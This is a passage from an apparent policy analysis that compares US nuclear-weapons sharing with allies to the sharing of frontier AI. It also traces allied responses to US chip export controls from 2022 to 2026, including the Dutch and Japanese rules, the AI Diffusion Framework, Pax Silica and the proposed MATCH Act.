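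But Soviet progress does not explain why Britain was the ally that benefited. The 1958 law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with a nation that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", and only Britain then qualified. Lewis Strauss, head of the American Atomic Energy Commission, had proposed limiting exchanges to allies that made "substantial and material contributions" to American security. British bases would have counted towards that condition, as well as British bombs.

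Britain also had knowledge worth trading. According to an American government paper written after the 1952 test, which the human rights group ICAAD has put online, British information had helped American intelligence on Soviet bombs. It also states that by withholding reactor technology "we force its development abroad", making other countries less dependent on the United States. This argument for sharing only makes sense once allies have shown they can build the technology themselves.

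The United States probably reopened access when it did because of Soviet progress, and gave that access to Britain because Britain had its own weapons. Suez may also have helped by giving both governments a reason to mend relations. With only one case, we cannot fully separate these causes. Having weapons was not enough, since France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, got no comparable agreement at the time.

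### Canada's choice not to build

Canada also took part in the wartime project. It had a seat on the committee, refined uranium, and built a research reactor with Britain at Chalk River, for which the Americans supplied heavy water. It probably had the means to build a bomb, but its government announced in December 1945 that it did not intend to.

In the 1948 negotiations the Canadians were on the British side. Lovett reported, however, that they had put in "some good words for our side" in London, and they were willing to press Britain to give up its uranium. Canada continued to exchange reactor research with both countries. The American paper that praised British intelligence also proposed developing a Canadian fuel design jointly, because it might more than double the output of a large American plant.

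Canada never received the weapon design information that Britain got in 1958. This is only weak evidence that building a bomb helped Britain regain access, because Canada did not want a bomb and had little reason to ask for the information. Canada also had less need for a bomb as insurance against abandonment, since the United States could hardly leave it undefended without exposing itself. An ally's wish for its own version of a decisive technology may depend as much on how easily the leader could abandon that ally as on whether the leader shares the technology.

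## Nuclear sharing in NATO and allies that sought their own weapons

Most American allies in the 1950s had no bomb of their own, as Britain did, and did not border the United States, as Canada did. They depended on an American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons, which became harder to believe after Sputnik. Van Hooft (2026) points out in *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* that in a European war the allies would be fighting for survival, while the United States could save itself by staying out. Doubts about the promise therefore grew as the American lead shrank. A growing American lead in AI could at first make such promises easier to believe, because the United States would risk little by keeping them if no rival could hurt it.

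Washington tried to make the promise believable by giving NATO allies a part in nuclear war while keeping control of the weapons. Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, distinguishes positive control, the assurance of being able to fire a weapon, from negative control, the ability to stop it being fired. Washington's two aims conflict because a European government cannot count on having an American bomb when it needs it if Washington can stop it being fired.

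### How the United States shared its weapons

The first American nuclear weapons for use in a European war arrived in September 1954, according to NATO. By 1966 there were more than 7,000 in Western Europe (Creedon 2026, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*). The Eisenhower administration assigned hundreds of weapons to allied air forces. The law kept them in American custody, but Eisenhower wanted that custody to become "titular possession only" and the Europeans to take over most of their own defence.

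By 1960 American control over some of the nuclear weapons shared with allies was weak in practice. That year investigators from Congress found West German aircraft on alert with nuclear weapons aboard and German pilots in the cockpits. A single American enlisted man guarded every one or two planes, and his instructions for stopping an unauthorised take-off were unclear or impractical. The Thor missiles in Britain were meant to be launched only if an American and a British officer each turned a key, but in 1959 a visiting congressman found a British officer holding both keys.

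For a few years, some allies could have fired a handful of American weapons on their own. Betts finds no sign that this eased European strategists' doubts, and it hardly could have, since few people outside the armed forces knew about it. The Kennedy administration then added permissive action links, coded locks that only the Americans could open, so allied pilots kept their nuclear role but could no longer use the weapons on their own.

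The Multilateral Force was an attempt to give allies a collective nuclear role instead. In 1960, American officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles under NATO's governing council. A later plan called for a fleet of ships with crews from several countries and jointly owned missiles, but the planners never settled who could order a launch. If every member had a veto, the fleet would probably never fire, but majority rule would require the United States to give up its own veto, which it refused to do. The fleet would also have been too small to fight a whole nuclear war, and the Europeans could not have stopped the Americans from using the rest of their arsenal. At the end of 1964, President Johnson stopped pressing allies to join.

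NATO turned to consultation instead and founded the Nuclear Planning Group in 1966. Every ally except France belongs to it and can discuss nuclear policy, plans, forces and exercises there. According to a 2022 NATO fact sheet, allied aircraft could carry out a nuclear mission only after the group had approved it and the American president and the British prime minister had authorised it. The fact sheet describes this as sharing the mission and the political responsibility, but not "the sharing of nuclear weapons."

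| Arrangement | What allies gained | What they did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons in loose American custody, 1950s | A physical role, and in practice the ability to fire a few weapons | Any legal right to fire them, or public reassurance |
| Dual keys | A physical veto over weapons based on their soil | The ability to fire if the United States refused |
| Multilateral Force (never built) | Would have given them part-ownership and places in the crews | Agreement on who could order a launch |
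| Coded locks and allied aircraft, since the 1960s | Training, aircraft and a visible part in the mission | Any use of the weapons without American codes |
| Nuclear Planning Group, since 1966 | Information about plans and a voice in policy | A veto over American weapons outside the NATO mission |

Betts concludes that sharing since the 1960s has been a symbolic compromise. An ally cannot use the weapons if the United States breaks its promise, and it cannot stop the United States from escalating against its wishes. This perhaps undervalues the information that allies received. Any nuclear escalation in Europe would have destroyed West German territory. The Nuclear Planning Group gave the West German government some insight into American planning and targeting, so it could at least object to the plans before a war started.

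### Allies that wanted more than a promise

Britain already had its own warheads but needed a way to deliver them. In 1960 it cancelled its own ballistic missile and planned to buy Skybolt, a bomber-launched missile that the United States was developing. The Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt in late 1962, after five failed tests and rising costs. The decision made sense for the United States, which had other missiles, but it threatened to end Britain's deterrent within a few years. In Nassau that December, Prime Minister Macmillan persuaded Kennedy to sell Britain the submarine-launched Polaris missile instead. Britain would build the warheads and submarines and assign the force to NATO, but could use it alone if its "supreme national interests" were at stake.

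The cancellation therefore tightened the alliance. A British prime minister could still order a launch without American permission, but Britain depended on the United States for the missiles. It got good terms partly because it already had warheads and bases to offer, and because Kennedy did not want Macmillan's government to fall.

In 1958 President de Gaulle of France proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct Western strategy together, including the use of nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower declined. Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles on terms like Britain's, and de Gaulle turned them down in January 1963. In March 1966 de Gaulle announced that France, which by then had a small nuclear force of its own, would leave NATO's integrated military command. NATO's headquarters and the American troops had to leave the country.

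But France stayed in the alliance, and in 1967 French and NATO commanders agreed on how their forces might fight together. France rejoined the military command in 2009 but is still not a member of the Nuclear Planning Group. Having its own bomb loosened France's ties to the alliance a good deal in peacetime, but it would probably have weakened cooperation in a war much less.

Researchers disagree about why Britain and France built their own nuclear forces. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang 2014) attributes both decisions to doubts about the American commitment. Betts thinks the main reason was that both countries still considered themselves great powers and wanted the highest military status whatever the United States did. Narang's explanation does not fit Britain's original decision, because ministers chose to build a bomb in January 1947, more than two years before the North Atlantic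 Treaty committed the United States to defend Britain. Attlee's main concern was security, but Bevin's wish for a bomb with a British flag on it fits Betts's explanation, as does de Gaulle's later wish for an equal say.

Three other allies made less progress toward their own weapons. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory. It discussed joint work on them with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958, until de Gaulle ended the talks, and then put its hopes in the Multilateral Force. In 1969 it signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them.

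South Korea's doubts began with American troop cuts. In 1969 President Nixon said allies should carry more of their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions in the country. President Park Chung-hee then started secret work towards a nuclear bomb. A few years later the Ford administration made him stop by putting pressure on him and dropping a plan to abolish a joint American and South Korean military organisation. President Carter later announced that the remaining division would leave too, but then reversed the decision.

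Taiwan began a secret nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Under American pressure in 1976 and 1977, it promised to stop work on extracting plutonium. The United States then ended its defence treaty with Taiwan, and the secret work resumed. In 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

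Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* that a state builds a bomb only if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers and is strong enough, relative to its enemies and allies, to complete the weapon. This rule fits most of these cases. Taiwan and South Korea had the motive but depended too heavily on the United States. France was strong enough to ignore American objections and was also further from the front line.

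### Whether guarantees, weapons or threats kept allies from building bombs

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. American officials often credit U.S. security guarantees for the smaller number, but the effect of these guarantees is hard to assess because the United States gives them mainly to states in danger, which are also the states most likely to want a bomb.

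To measure how guarantees affect the spread of nuclear weapons, researchers have to compare states that face similar threats. Suppose, for illustration, that a guarantee halves the chance that a threatened state starts a bomb programme, from 40 to 20 percent, and that 2 percent of safe states start one. If the United States guarantees 20 threatened states and leaves out 5 threatened and 75 safe ones, about 4 of the 20 guaranteed states (20 percent) start a programme, as do 3 or 4 of the other 80 (about 4 percent). Comparing these two rates would wrongly suggest that guarantees make states more likely to seek a bomb, because most of the states without guarantees are safe.

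Bleek and Lorber (2014), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They found that security guarantees significantly reduce the tendency to seek nuclear weapons, an effect that other research at the time had questioned. The South Korean case only partly supports this finding, since South Korea had a defence treaty throughout and still started a nuclear weapons programme when American troops left.

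Weapons on an ally's soil may reassure it more than words do. Reiter argues in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* that a commitment reduces the fear of abandonment, and with it the motive to build a bomb, but that a threatened state may refuse foreign nuclear weapons because it fears entrapment in an ally's war. Denmark and Norway, for example, joined NATO but would not accept nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime.

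Foreign-based weapons also seem to do little to deter attacks. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* uses data on nuclear deployments abroad from 1950 to 2000 and finds that a formal alliance with a nuclear state helps deter attacks. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014) explain in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* that stationing the weapons locally adds little. *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), from the same data project, finds that nuclear states based weapons abroad to protect allies and project power, and hardly at all to stop allies building their own. If so, any restraint the weapons produced was mostly a side effect.

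Gene Gerzhoy's 2015 study of West Germany emphasizes coercion. He argues that guarantees alone do not explain restraint, because a threatened ally that doubts its protector has good reason to want a bomb. In his account, the United States threatened to withdraw its military protection unless West Germany gave up its nuclear ambitions. Such a threat works when the ally depends on its protector and also receives assurances in return. Ford's dealings with Park fit this pattern well.

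Alexander Lanoszka disagrees in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), which covers West Germany, Japan and South Korea in detail and Britain, France, Norway, Australia and Taiwan more briefly. He finds that alliances prevent proliferation less well than most people assume, and that it is easier to keep an ally from starting a programme than to stop one. American troops in the region matter most for making the nuclear promise credible. He thinks deliberate coercion did less than Gerzhoy claims, and that an ally's economic and technological reliance on the United States did the most to halt a programme already under way.

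These explanations are hard to separate. A guarantee both reassures an ally and gives the United States something to take away, so a statistical link between guarantees and restraint is consistent with both Bleek and Lorber's explanation and Gerzhoy's. Scholars also classify the cases differently. Narang treats Taiwan and South Korea as allies that did not pursue nuclear weapons, while van Hooft lists both among those that considered or started a programme. There are perhaps a dozen relevant allies, so reclassifying two could change the result.

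Lanoszka's finding about reliance probably matters most for AI. A government that seeks independence from the United States by building its own AI still depends on it if the project uses American chips and cloud software, as South Korea depended on Western suppliers for its reactors. Washington could slow such a project without threatening to withdraw troops.

### American guarantees in late 2026

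The United States is reducing its conventional role in Europe while keeping its nuclear one. Its 2026 National Defense Strategy expects NATO allies to take primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defence, with "critical but more limited U.S. support". Under Secretary Elbridge Colby has told allies that the nuclear guarantee remains. The strategy uses nearly the same words about South Korea, but after a sentence about deterring North Korea in general, so they could be read as limiting nuclear support too. Creedon, a former American nuclear official, hopes that reading is wrong and that nobody takes the passage as an invitation to build a South Korean bomb.

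Allies had other reasons for doubt this year. The administration threatened to annex Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. It also started a war against Iran without notifying its allies, then threatened to leave NATO when they did not send ships to the Persian Gulf. In August Colby briefed NATO on a review of American forces in Europe, according to NATO's *Secretary General welcomes United States Under Secretary of War for Policy* (2026). Euronews' *‘We still love you’* (2026) reported that by October the American ambassador to NATO was reassuring Europeans about the pullback.

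Meanwhile, more allies want a nuclear role. An estimate in Army Recognition puts about 100 American nuclear bombs in Europe, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and Britain. Poland and Lithuania confirmed in June that they were discussing a larger part in nuclear deterrence (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026), though Poland denied any plan to host the weapons. Kochis (2026) explains that the talks concern basing nuclear-capable aircraft further east, not new depots. A NATO official said that the work had nothing to do with the cuts in conventional forces.

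Even so, the eastern allies may end up with fewer American troops and more nuclear-capable aircraft. This is a poor exchange if Lanoszka is right that troops make the American promise of protection credible, and if Fuhrmann and Sechser are right that stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's territory adds little. Poland and its neighbours may still prefer it to troop cuts with nothing in return.

They are also preparing to rely less on the United States. In March President Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal and adopt a policy of "forward deterrence", under which allies could take part in French nuclear exercises and France could temporarily send nuclear-capable aircraft to their territory. Britain and France had agreed to coordinate more closely on nuclear matters in July 2025. Van Hooft considers the spread of long-range precision missiles among allies the most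 concrete result of the doubts so far. He expects more states to make technical preparations for a bomb, but not to rush to build one.

South Korea has no equivalent of France to turn to. In 2023 it and the United States set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, which Betts compares to NATO's planning group. The declaration that created the group also affirmed South Korea's full confidence in the American guarantee. In *Preventing the Nuclear Jungle*, Bradley (2024) calls for more such consultation in Asia, arguing that allies need more certainty than enemies do. An enemy may hold back if there is some chance of American retaliation, but an ally does not want its survival to depend on that chance.

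In November, *NATO 3.0 is taking shape* (Olech, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had named Poland a pillar of the new arrangement and that Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia were expected to join regular consultations in 2027. American attention to China, disputes over burden sharing and the war in Ukraine are enough to explain all of this without an expected lead in AI.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

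*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. They cover the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The works also list large differences between the two technologies. AI is software, it changes much faster, private companies lead it, and inspectors would struggle to verify what anyone is doing with it. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed and makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In some cases, the useful lesson is that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

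Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, are more critical of the nuclear analogy. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with no equivalent of enriched uranium or plutonium, which a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest, but they can be smuggled, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They also argue that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. They accept, however, that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage. Their objection is therefore strong for today's models but weaker for a decisive lead, the case that matters most here.

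Nuclear sharing and AI sharing differ most in what happens when the United States does nothing. A nuclear bomb stored in the Netherlands stays locked until an American sends the code, whereas a model that a Dutch hospital uses over the internet works until an American switches it off. Withholding the code would hurt an ally only in a war, but withdrawing the model would hurt it the same day. Access to AI therefore gives an ally much more in peacetime, but it also gives the United States a threat it can use in an ordinary trade dispute.

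The United States could in principle create an equivalent of the dual key by placing an encrypted copy of a model in a guarded data centre on allied soil, where it would run only with both governments' consent. But the ally would want a system that keeps running unless both governments agree to stop it. The United States would also run a risk it never ran with bombs, because a thief who copied the model's weights could make as many further copies as he liked. Washington might well be more reluctant to station a frontier model in Germany than it was to station nuclear weapons there.

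Locks for AI modeled on permissive action links would require trust between the countries installing them. Hatz reports a study of American nuclear safety cooperation which found that more complex technology requires more trust, because helping to install a safeguard can expose secrets. That study looked at help to Russia and China, and trust should be easier among allies.

Nuclear weapons also stay useful for much longer than AI models. The latest version of the American bomb in Europe took ten years and about $10 billion to develop. The Nassau agreement gave Britain decades of independence in a single deal, and Britain kept its Polaris missiles in service until 1996. A single transfer of a frontier model could not give an ally that kind of independence, because the model would be ordinary within a year. The ally would need a steady supply of new models, which the United States could stop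 at any time.

Private ownership makes AI easier to share with allies than nuclear weapons in one way and harder in another. American AI companies want foreign customers, whereas no company was trying to sell hydrogen bombs to allies. But presidents who promised allies a role in the nuclear mission controlled the weapons, while private companies own the AI models.

Symbolic sharing is also less useful for AI than for nuclear weapons. NATO's aircraft and exercises can help deter Russia even if no ally could fire a weapon alone, because deterrence depends on what Russia believes about the whole alliance. A ceremonial role in running a model would not improve a country's medicines, factories or cyber defences, since that requires using the model itself.

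The Nuclear Planning Group is the part of NATO's nuclear sharing that would apply best to AI. A similar body for military AI could give allies information about what American systems can do and a say in the rules for using them. Its members would have to agree on the rules in advance, because the systems might make thousands of decisions a day, too many to consult thirty governments about each one. It would also have the same weakness as the Nuclear Planning Group, because the United States could use systems outside the agreement without asking its allies.

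## Allied reactions to US controls on AI chips, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. It needed the help of its allies' chip equipment makers, because American companies lead in intangible goods, such as chip designs and design software, and controls on those are hard to enforce (Centre for European Reform, 2024).

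An ally might restrict its own sales because it also fears China, because American law can punish its companies, or because it hopes for something in return. Its behaviour gives some clue to the motive. A government that fears China is likely to act with little pressure. One that fears American law is likely to act when its companies face a penalty, and to do just enough to avoid it. One that hopes for a reward is likely to lose interest if Washington withholds it.

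Allies' motives for complying with the controls matter because a decisive American lead would weaken their fear of China and make promises of rewards less credible. But it would probably strengthen American legal leverage, since foreign companies would need American technology even more.

### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, claims authority over some goods that never enter the United States. Under its foreign direct product rule, American law covers certain foreign-made items if a company used American technology, software or tools to make them. The version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) covers a listed chipmaking machine bound for China if any of these is true:

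- The machine is itself the direct product of specified American technology or software.
- It comes from a factory whose main equipment is a product of such technology.
- It contains a part, such as a chip, that comes from such a factory.

The condition about parts covers almost everything because BIS tells exporters to presume that any chip has passed through at least one American tool. One chip inside a Dutch machine can therefore be enough to meet it. Under a separate rule, BIS normally ignores a foreign product if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually up to 25 percent for sales to China. For the listed machines, BIS set that threshold at zero if they contain an American chip.

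A company that breaks the US controls can lose its American suppliers. This is a serious threat to ASML, which makes light sources for its lithography machines in San Diego.

The 2024 rule also exempts companies in many allied countries. It does not require an American licence from a company whose country is on an approved list or has equivalent controls, unless the company has a parent in China or another state under an American arms embargo. An ally can therefore free its companies from the licence requirement by adopting equivalent controls.

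### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The first large set of controls, which took effect in October 2022, required licences for sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of tools for making advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse a licence for tools going to a Chinese-owned factory that made logic chips at 16 nanometres or below. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) states that the department had "briefed and consulted" close allies, but the text of the rule (BIS, 2022) calls the new chip control unilateral. The rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, even with foreign equipment, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

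The US controls put American makers of chipmaking tools at risk of losing sales to Dutch and Japanese competitors, so Washington pressed both governments to adopt similar controls. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it.

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch government told parliament that it would require licences to export the most advanced chipmaking equipment. Its letter stressed the importance of chips for "future military and civilian applications" (quoted in WorldECR, *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls*, 2023) and did not name China. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher later said that the government had acted "on national security grounds" (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). The rules took effect on 1 September.

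Japan announced controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment on 31 March 2023, and they took effect in July. According to the trade ministry, METI, the trade minister cited military uses of chips and a worsening security environment, but also "the most recent trends in export controls" in relevant countries. The rules did not single out China, but Beijing objected on the day Tokyo confirmed that its foreign minister would visit China that weekend, the first such visit in more than three years (AFP's *Japan unveils export control plans for chip equipment* (2023)).

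The timing suggests that American pressure mattered in both Japan and the Netherlands, since neither had announced such controls before October 2022. Japan probably had more reason of its own to act, because it is close to China and Chinese military power has grown. The Dutch controls look more like a response to pressure. The Netherlands had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, also after American lobbying.

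Compliance cost little at first. The Dutch rules covered only the most advanced of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type, and the company did not expect a material effect on its finances (ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023)). China still provided 27 percent of its revenue in 2025, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, the Washington think tank CSIS's critique of the latest American proposals. Chinese retaliation was a greater risk. Days after the Dutch published their rules, Beijing announced controls on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.

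The Dutch gained some control over their own exports. In October 2023 BIS claimed authority over two older ASML machines that the Dutch rules did not cover, by setting the threshold for American parts at zero. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for the same two models, so ASML could apply in The Hague instead of Washington. The Dutch government had adopted a policy it had not chosen in 2023 so that it could administer the policy itself, which is the clearest sign of US legal leverage in the Dutch case. Japan and the Netherlands were also on the approved list in December 2024. This looks like a reward for earlier cooperation, although the list included more than 30 countries, many of which made no such machines.

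CSIS argues that neither country can impose controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control regime of about 40 states that decides by consensus. This seems too strong, since both governments adopted national controls in 2023. But to go much further, they would have to change national rules again, probably against domestic opposition.

### South Korea's factories in China

South Korea did not announce matching controls in 2023. Its main problem was that its two large memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, had spent tens of billions of dollars on factories in China. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a large share of its working memory in Wuxi. Both companies need American, Dutch and Japanese tools to keep those factories up to date.

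Under the 2022 rule, BIS was to judge licences for factories in China owned by companies from allied countries case by case, and it gave Samsung and SK Hynix a one-year waiver. In 2023 it replaced the waiver with open-ended permission. In August 2025 it announced that it would withdraw that permission at the end of the year, and the companies went back to one-year approvals. This is a small example of the commitment problem. Because the companies could not move their factories once they had built them, Washington could change the terms and demand something new each year.

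South Korea was also missing from the approved list of December 2024. The same rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, including the memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make with American tools. Seoul could have obtained an exemption for its toolmakers by adopting equivalent controls, but that would have invited Chinese retaliation against the two companies' factories.

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) counts South Korea, Singapore and India among the "technological swing states", which delay commitments and align selectively to stay connected to both superpowers. The description fits Seoul's caution on chips better than its defence policy, since South Korea relies on American troops. Controls on the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC weaken two competitors of South Korean companies, but could also stop those companies from servicing their own factories in China.

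South Korea's compliance is weak evidence that it shares American fears about Chinese AI, because a company that needs American permission every year has to comply whether or not its government is worried.

### Ranking allies in the AI Diffusion Framework

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Under earlier controls, the United States had asked allies to restrict exports to China. The framework also limited how many chips most allies could buy, so that the largest AI projects would stay in the United States and a few trusted countries.

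| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | The United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Second | Most of the world, including Poland, Portugal, Greece, the Baltic states, Israel, Singapore, India and the Philippines | A basic national cap of about 50,000 chips from 2025 to 2027 |
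| Third | China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo | Almost none |

The cap was measured in the computing power of Nvidia's H100, then a standard AI chip. A second-tier country's basic allowance for three years was equivalent to 50,000 H100s, half the number that one American company, xAI, already had at a single site in 2024. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double its allowance, and a company that met strict security standards could apply for up to about 320,000 chips over two years. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the cap. American cloud companies could also build in second-tier countries, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI compute in any one of them.

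Nineteen of NATO's 32 members and 17 of the EU's 27 were in the second tier. They included Poland, which spent a larger share of its income on defence than the United States. Portugal, a founding member of NATO, was in the second tier, while neutral Ireland, which hosts many American data centres, was in the first. First-tier access did not depend on a defence treaty. American officials worried mostly about chips leaking to China and about where the most powerful models would be trained. All the main chip suppliers (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan) were in the first tier.

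The European Commission expressed concern the same day and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The framework also divided the EU's single market, in which goods are supposed to move freely, by placing Germany in the first tier but not Poland. Poland's digital minister protested, and the Swiss and Israeli governments had similar reasons to object. None of the excluded allies threatened to leave an alliance or cut defence cooperation. They mostly asked for a place in the first tier, which suggests that fear of losing access to chips pulled them towards Washington.

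On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. The allies' protests may have contributed to the decision, but Nvidia and other American firms had also lobbied hard against the rule, and the new administration preferred to make deals with one government at a time. It announced large chip deals in the Gulf the same week.

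The AI Diffusion Framework is probably the best available evidence of how a US government might treat allies if it expected AI to be decisive. It sorted them by usefulness and by the risk that they would leak technology. The 18 partners with privileged status lost it after four months, which shows that US promises can also be withdrawn quickly. The loss did them no harm, but they had no means of preventing it.

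### Relaxation for China and pressure on allies

The Trump administration then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The argument, as Reiners explains in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (2026), was that tight controls only gave the Chinese market to Huawei. The deal made it harder to justify asking allies to give up sales, because a Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should stop selling machines that make less advanced chips if the United States could sell the H200 to China.

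In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to China, restrict five named Chinese chip companies, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the foreign direct product rule would apply more widely to those allies' companies. The bill would also restrict servicing of machines that Chinese factories already own.

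The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, flew to Washington in June to lobby against the bill. According to Bits&Chips, he said the Netherlands shared American concerns about sensitive technology but insisted on making its own export decisions. At that point the bill looked unlikely to pass.

### Joining Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, offered allies a more cooperative arrangement. In a political declaration that is not legally binding, its members promise to work together on the supply chain for AI, including minerals, energy, chips and data centres, and to depend less on China. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia joined before the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, along with the Netherlands, Germany and Greece, and the American official in charge expected 24 members by the end of that week, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes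 at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on Western reports.

France had resisted the initiative, which French critics called an attempt to "colonize Europe". Reiners reports that France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip controls, including those on ASML's machines. The EU did not get what it most wanted, a guarantee of access to American chips and models.

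Shared fear of China explains a good part of the EU's decision to join. China had restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, hurting European manufacturers that had no part in the American dispute, and the EU was already preparing tougher trade measures against Beijing. European officials also hoped for something in return, and were still asking for access when they signed. Legal leverage played little direct part, because the United States could not punish a company for its government's refusal to sign. The EU joined within weeks of the June order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models, so this display of American control over AI did not stop Europe from moving closer to the United States, though it gave Europeans a reason to look for alternatives.

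### The assurance under strain

The informal assurance came under strain within five months. In November a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China weakened Jensen Huang, the company's head and perhaps the most influential opponent of strict controls. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes how congressional hawks moved to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reports that a vote might still be delayed until the new year.

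The proposed MATCH Act would cost ASML much more than the 2023 rules did. China now accounts for about a fifth of the company's sales. JPMorgan estimates that the controls would cut ASML's expected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*). Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan would face the same rules.

European governments reacted more firmly than they had in 2023. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, according to a POLITICO report relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (*European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill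 "extremely unwise" two days later, and President Macron urged solidarity with any member state under economic pressure (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026).

In the *Europe 2031* scenario, the other EU members give the Dutch little support when the United States demands a similar ban. The real response has been more supportive so far, though statements commit governments to little. Germany also has a direct interest, because the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf supply ASML. The French trade minister said only that Europe was worried and would see what Congress decided.

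The White House told the EU that the bill was Congress's initiative, according to a European official in the Taiwanese report. That may be true, but it shows the same weakness as the Quebec Agreement, in which an ally relied on a president's private promise and Congress later passed a law that took no account of it. Reiners notes that the president would have discretion over how strictly to enforce the act. The Netherlands would then depend on whoever holds the office.

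CSIS adds that tariffs and threats against a NATO ally have made cooperation with Washington harder to justify to Dutch and Japanese voters. BIS has also lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, so the United States may be less able to reach a new one even if it wants to. Some Europeans may fear that refusing to comply would lead to tariffs or the loss of American weapons and intelligence. That fear would connect chip controls to the defence alliance, and should be strongest in countries close to Russia.

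Even governments that distrust China may not want the United States to pull far ahead in AI. Reiners argues that Europe's China policy is defensive, and that European governments do not share the US interest in undermining the Chinese AI industry. They benefit from Chinese competition, which gives them cheaper models and an alternative to American suppliers. On this view, an ally may restrict machines that could help the Chinese army and still resist controls that mainly widen the American lead. This distinction is hard to apply because the same chips have military and commercial uses.

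Refusing could also weaken the Netherlands' own leverage. Participants at a June 2026 workshop suggested that a country may be able to use its hold on the AI supply chain only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers (Stanford Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*). The Dutch threat is strong for now because ASML has no replacement. But if the MATCH Act passes, the Dutch government will have 150 days to decide whether to copy the American rules, bargain for something in return, or refuse and see how far Washington would go in punishing a company that the American AI industry depends on.

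## The 2026 cut-off of frontier models and the dispute over allied access

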